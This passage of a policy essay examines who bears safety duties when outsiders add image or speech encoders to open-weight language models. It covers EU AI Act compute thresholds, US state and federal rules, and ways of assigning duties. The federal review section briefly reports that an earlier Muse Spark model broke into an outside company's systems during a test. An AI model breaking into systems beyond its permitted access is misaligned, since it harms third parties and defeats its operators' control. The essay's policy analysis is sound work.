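Testing a model under this assumption is also cheap, at least for images. If a developer skips the test and is wrong, other people bear the harm. And if "we only released text" is an acceptable answer, developers have a reason to leave out whichever input would be most awkward to test.

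Taken literally, though, a rule covering "every input" would be too strict. Nobody can test encoders that don't exist yet, and a developer that had to rule out harm from all of them could never release anything. A workable rule would cover inputs that already have a good open encoder and are relevant to a danger the developer is already testing for. For most models in 2026, those inputs are images and speech, plus protein and DNA sequences if the model is strong in biology.

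### The case for leaving grafts alone

Others think grafts add little danger and much value. A malicious user can already download a multimodal model with better vision than any of these grafts, and few people seem to be using the grafts. Hugging Face reports 24 monthly downloads of Baseten's main build, 238 of QuixiAI's conversion, 221 of *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* and 8 of a480's graft. These counts exclude copies from other sources, and a single user could do serious harm, but the numbers don't suggest a rush to exploit a new ability.

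Open weights benefit users by letting them add the input types they need without asking permission. Solaiman and colleagues point out that running a model locally gives the user more privacy and a version that doesn't change without warning. A hospital could attach an encoder for its own scans without sending patients' images to an outside company. Blind people could have their post, including bank statements, read aloud without uploading it. Researchers also benefit, since much of what is known about how image vectors behave inside a language model, and about how refusals carry over to speech, comes from experiments with frozen open-weight models.

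Mozilla gives examples from communities that commercial developers neglect. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. These systems are small and purpose-built, so they are better evidence for open models in general than for grafts onto very large ones. But the Māori example also suggests a use for grafts. Training a speech connector can cost under $100, so if an open encoder handles its language well enough, a community could add that language to a strong model on its own machines and keep control of the recordings.

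The medical benefits are plausible but less certain. MEDGPT-OSS needed far more training than a connector does, and a model that was given vision at low cost and reads small print badly should not interpret X-rays unsupervised.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. When deciding what to test, a developer can assume that image input will be added, and still release the model if the test shows little added danger. That will be the usual result while strong multimodal models are free to download. The hard case is a text-only model that contains clearly more knowledge of a dangerous subject than any open model that takes images. Withholding the image components would then gain only weeks or months. The developer would have to delay the backbone or give it only to vetted users, and the hospitals and language communities would have to wait too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated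 a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so that choice still rests largely with the developer in the United States.

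## Who is legally responsible for the modified model

Z.ai trained the backbone of Baseten's graft, Moonshot AI made the encoder and Baseten trained the connector. If someone used the result to cause harm, it isn't obvious which of them should be held responsible. Z.ai has the staff and money for safety testing, but it didn't add the image input and had given up the right to stop others from adding it. Baseten added the image input and is a company that a regulator can contact. Other builders publish under account names such as a480 or 0xSero, and one spent only about $20. A legal duty to run expert-written safety tests would cost that person far more than the graft did, and a regulator might never learn who they are.

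### The one-third rule in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, unless the release is open-source. That exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, whatever the licence.

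The Act recognises that someone can modify one general-purpose model into another, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is the amount of computing:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}},$$

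where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a fixed one instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of $10^{25}$ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. For any other model it is a third of $10^{23}$, the Commission's rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

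The rule still seems to stand, since a European Commission Q&A published after the guidelines repeats the one-third criterion and both fallbacks. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A lawyer could argue that giving image input to a text-only model significantly changes its capabilities, however little computing it took. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. A hobbyist could also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial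 activity", which may not include a weekend project posted for free.

### Baseten's graft and the threshold

Training a connector through a frozen backbone takes about four operations per active parameter per token. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, and Baseten's first training stage in July used 132,000 examples, counting both passes through the data. If each example had 1,000 tokens, an assumption, the total is

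$$4 \times (40 \times 10^9) \times 132{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19}.$$

The table compares this with the two fallbacks and with the figure in the Commission's 2025 draft, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reported it. The costs are based on the assumption that an H200 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $3.50 an hour.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of Baseten's first stage | Cost of that much computing |
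|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 140 | $7,300 |
| Fallback, ordinary model | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 1,600 | $81,000 |
| Fallback, systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 158,000 | $8.1 million |

Baseten's reinforcement learning would add too little to the total to matter. If it used as many answers as the October recipe (eight for each of 16,384 problems) and each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, writing the answers and training on them would take about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The total for the whole graft would still be less than 1/180 of the lower fallback.

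The main criterion is even harder to meet. Write $N$ for the backbone's active parameters, $T_g$ for the tokens used to train the graft and $T_o$ for the tokens used to train the original model. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the graft passes the one-third mark when

$$\frac{4 N T_g}{6 N T_o} > \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad T_g > \tfrac{1}{2}\, T_o.$$

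The size of the model cancels out, so a builder would have to train the connector on more than half as many tokens as the developer used for the entire language model. No plausible graft with a frozen backbone comes close to that. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, half is 16 trillion tokens, whereas a480 used at most about 205 million.

Heavier modifications can also stay below the limits. Retraining all of gpt-oss-20b to make MEDGPT-OSS took about 2,700 processor-hours. Even at a generous $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, that is under $10^{22}$ operations, less than a third of the lower fallback.

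For a model that incorporates existing weights, the Commission wants the cumulative total to include the computing used to train those weights. If a regulator applied this to the modification itself, the encoder's earlier training would count, and the total would be much larger. An encoder of MoonViT's size would exceed the lower fallback after processing about 15 billion pictures of 896 patches each, which is conceivable for one that two large companies trained in turn. But Baseten did none of that training, and the Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so this reading seems unlikely to prevail.

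Legal responsibility also depends on who modifies the model. The Commission treats all further development by a provider of its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. DeepSeek's existing duties therefore extended to the new version of V4 Flash when it added vision, however little compute it used. No provider duties arose when a480 added vision to the same backbone.

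### What the original developer must foresee

The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. It doesn't address small modifications here, but the natural inference is that the original provider can foresee their effects and has to allow for them in its own risk assessment. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this inference, since it includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread through the firms and people who build on a model.

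On that reading, a developer releasing a strong text-only model in late 2026 should expect someone to add image or speech input. An encoder for a new laboratory instrument is much harder to predict, and it would be unreasonable to blame the model's developer for not foreseeing it.

However, the duty to assess systemic risk applies only to models classified as having systemic risk, and GLM-5.2 may not be one. It has 40 billion active parameters, so its training would reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations after about 42 trillion tokens. If Z.ai used 32 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4 Flash, the main training run took about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Later training also counts, so the total could be above or below the threshold. V4 Flash's total is about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of how much computation its training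 used, but unless it does so for V4 Flash, neither DeepSeek nor a480 has a duty under these rules to assess the systemic risk of a480's graft.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The *General FAQ* sets out no separate rule for inputs that outsiders add. In its other FAQ, the European Commission cites parts of the safety chapter on a model's autonomy and tool use. Users often connect tools after release, so a signatory that already considers them has little reason to ignore encoders. This is an argument by analogy, so an explicit line in the Code would be better. The Commission expects to consider updates to the Code at least every two years.

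If GLM-5.2 does carry systemic risk, Z.ai's duty to assess it continued after release, because the Commission expects assessment for as long as the model is available. Z.ai would have to take Baseten's graft into account once it appeared, but by then Z.ai could only warn users or change the next release.

### Duties that depend on use

A builder who is not covered by the rules for models can still be covered by those for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification or a new use can move a system into a stricter risk category. For example, if a firm added image input to an office chatbot and then used it to rank job applicants from video interviews, the system would probably become high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for such a system until 2 December 2027.

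The Act already bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used a speech graft to monitor the mood of call-centre staff would break the ban, regardless of who trained the connector or how much computing the training took. These rules handle ordinary commercial misuse fairly well, but they do little about a person who downloads a graft for help with a virus culture, because that danger doesn't come from a product on the market.

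Under the Act, a firm also counts as a model's provider, even if it trained nothing, when it builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU after the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. GLM-5.2 has no regional limits, so this rule doesn't apply to it. But a developer that wants to avoid European duties can pass them on to such firms by excluding the EU in its licence.

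### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has used the lightest of these powers first. Its AI Office sent the first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

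On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall works against a company that keeps its model on its own servers. For an open-weight model, the Commission could get the developer to take down the official files and perhaps persuade hosting sites to do the same, but anyone who already has the backbone and a 99-megabyte connector would keep both.

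Staffing also limits what the Commission can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. A team of that size can supervise a few dozen large providers, but it can't examine every connector on Hugging Face. If a lower threshold turned thousands of hobbyists into providers, nobody would check whether most of them met their duties.

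### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU rule, so the closest comparisons are state laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis, California's SB 53 counts the computing used for retraining toward a model's total. An Illinois law names development as a trigger for legal duties, but the main disclosure duties in these laws begin when a developer deploys the model.

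For a graft, it matters whose computing counts toward California's total. If the total includes the original developer's training, someone who attaches a $20 connector to a model above the state's threshold could fall into the same legal category as the company that trained the model, which would be absurd for a hobbyist. If only the builder's own computing counts, no graft will come close to the threshold, and grafts are left out completely. In Illinois, a court might have to decide whether training 50 million parameters in front of a frozen model counts as developing a model. A firm that sells access to grafts in these states has reason to get legal advice, but a pseudonymous builder is unlikely to do so.

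### Federal review and export controls

The federal government began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group for smaller technology firms. The campaign opposed restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea. But he does not think a company should be exempt from testing because it plans to publish the weights. Meta, for instance, planned to release the weights of a new version of Muse Spark, after the previous version broke into an outside company's systems during a test.

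Critics reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to omit the safeguards. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because their safeguards are easier to remove and the developer can't respond. A better argument for review is that it can measure dangerous capabilities as well as refusals, if it also tests the model with added inputs.

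MacCarthy also thinks a ban on models that fail review would be enforceable. Most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. This argument is more convincing for GLM-5.2, which needs eight expensive processors, than for gpt-oss-20b with a connector, which runs on a gaming computer. A ban would also stop legitimate users before it stopped determined criminals.

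Congress has concentrated on where models come from. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Grafts make this harder to know; Baseten's package, for example, carries Baseten's name but contains components from two Chinese companies. A useful inventory would therefore have to list every component.

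A more basic problem with export controls is that a developer can't withdraw copies of weights it has already published. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked, though clumsily, because Anthropic controlled the servers. Z.ai can't switch off the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines, and as a Chinese company it can publish from China anyway.

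Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they apply "at the right chokepoints". For grafts, the likely chokepoints are unpublished weights and the processors needed to run the largest models. Controlling connectors makes little sense because they are easy to recreate.

### Three ways to assign duties

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches governments could take when people modify someone else's model. They could impose duties on the modifiers, impose them on the original developers, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

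Duties on modifiers reach the person who made the change. That person has the weights and can test the finished model, which its original developer may never see. These duties could include checking for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues would impose them only where the modification is likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and where regulating the modifier would meaningfully reduce it. The second condition rules out most grafts. If a480 had to run a virology test, a480 would probably publish the graft anonymously or not at all, and neither would stop the next builder.

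The number of people who modify models is another obstacle. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Few builders know how the original developer trained or tested the backbone. The researchers also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification. That makes it difficult to justify a heavy burden on so many people.

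Placing duties on original developers requires far fewer inspections, since one test of GLM-5.2 with a good image encoder is relevant to every later image graft. The main objection is that no developer can predict every modification, so the duty has to specify the inputs it covers. Even then, as Williams and colleagues point out, a regulator that can act only against the original developer has no remedy when that developer's precautions fail.

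Guidance costs the least and can change quickly. It could recommend that builders publish the model's score with the images withheld, run a basic refusal test and list whose components they used. Many would probably comply, since most of the builders described here already publish candid lists of failures. But guidance has no effect on someone who deliberately trains a connector to weaken refusals. Liability law could give builders a stronger reason to take care, but a victim would have to identify the builder and prove that the connector contributed to the harm. Even then, a builder who spent $20 may be unable to pay damages.

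Governments can also offer developers financial incentives. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise to pay for American open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Those standards could include a test with images and speech. The payments would reward careful developers without creating duties for hobbyists, but they would not directly influence Z.ai or DeepSeek, whose models most of the large grafts use.

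Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, then adding duties for original developers, and regulating modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order suits grafts well. For images and speech, the original developer is best placed to test and can anticipate the change. A builder who attaches a specialist encoder, such as one for virus genomes, is an exception because the encoder may add dangerous knowledge of its own. Such a builder is also more likely to be a laboratory or company that can afford a test.

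### Computing power or new capability as the trigger

Even limited duties on modifiers need a rule for deciding who has them. A threshold based on training compute has advantages: builders can calculate their figure before training starts, regulators can check it against hardware records, and small projects know they are exempt. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which is precise enough when a modification uses a thousandth of the threshold amount.

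But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve models after training. Most of these methods helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company could pass the one-third threshold by training a model on billions of pages of poetry without making it more dangerous, while adding a protein encoder with a small connector could make it much more dangerous and stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because any figure low enough to include Baseten's modification would also include thousands of ordinary fine-tunes.

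The alternative is to look at what the modified model can do. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach for the Commission's research service. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or failing that, use proxies such as the computing power and data used. The Commission says the series of studies that includes this paper informed its guidelines, so it evidently knew of the option and still chose computing power as its measure.

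A graft shows how much depends on the questions in such a comparison. Suppose a share $w$ of the test requires images and the rest is text. A frozen backbone answers the text questions as before, apart from random variation, so the overall change is

$$\Delta = (1 - w) \times 0 + w\,(s_{\text{graft}} - s_{\text{original}}).$$

Baseten's October graft raised GLM-5.2's score on MMMU-Pro by 14.5 points. If image questions like those in MMMU-Pro made up a tenth of the regulator's test, the overall score would rise by about 1.5 points, which looks trivial. If they made up the whole test, the score would rise by 14.5 points. A test written for a text-only model would have no image questions, so it would show no change even though the model had gained a new input.

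A capability trigger also means that someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. A hobbyist can't run a virology test, and a regulator wouldn't want to hand out the questions. Results depend on the prompts, the settings and the tester's skill, so a builder could choose the conditions that showed the smallest change. Capability is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but testing it is slow and expensive, and the results are easy to dispute.

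A simpler trigger for legal duties would be a modification that lets the model take a kind of input its developer never tested. Anyone can check this in the model card. On its own, this trigger would still cover far too many people, including someone who adds vision to a small model so that it can read a blind relative's mail. It would work better if it applied only when the builder also either offers the model commercially at scale or adds an encoder from a listed dangerous field, such as virus genetics. Baseten would then have duties for the service it sells, a laboratory that released a virus-genome graft would have them from the first download, and the builder of the $20 weekend project would have none. The list would need regular updates, and a malicious builder would ignore the rule, but the duties would fall on people whom a regulator can find and who can afford to meet them.
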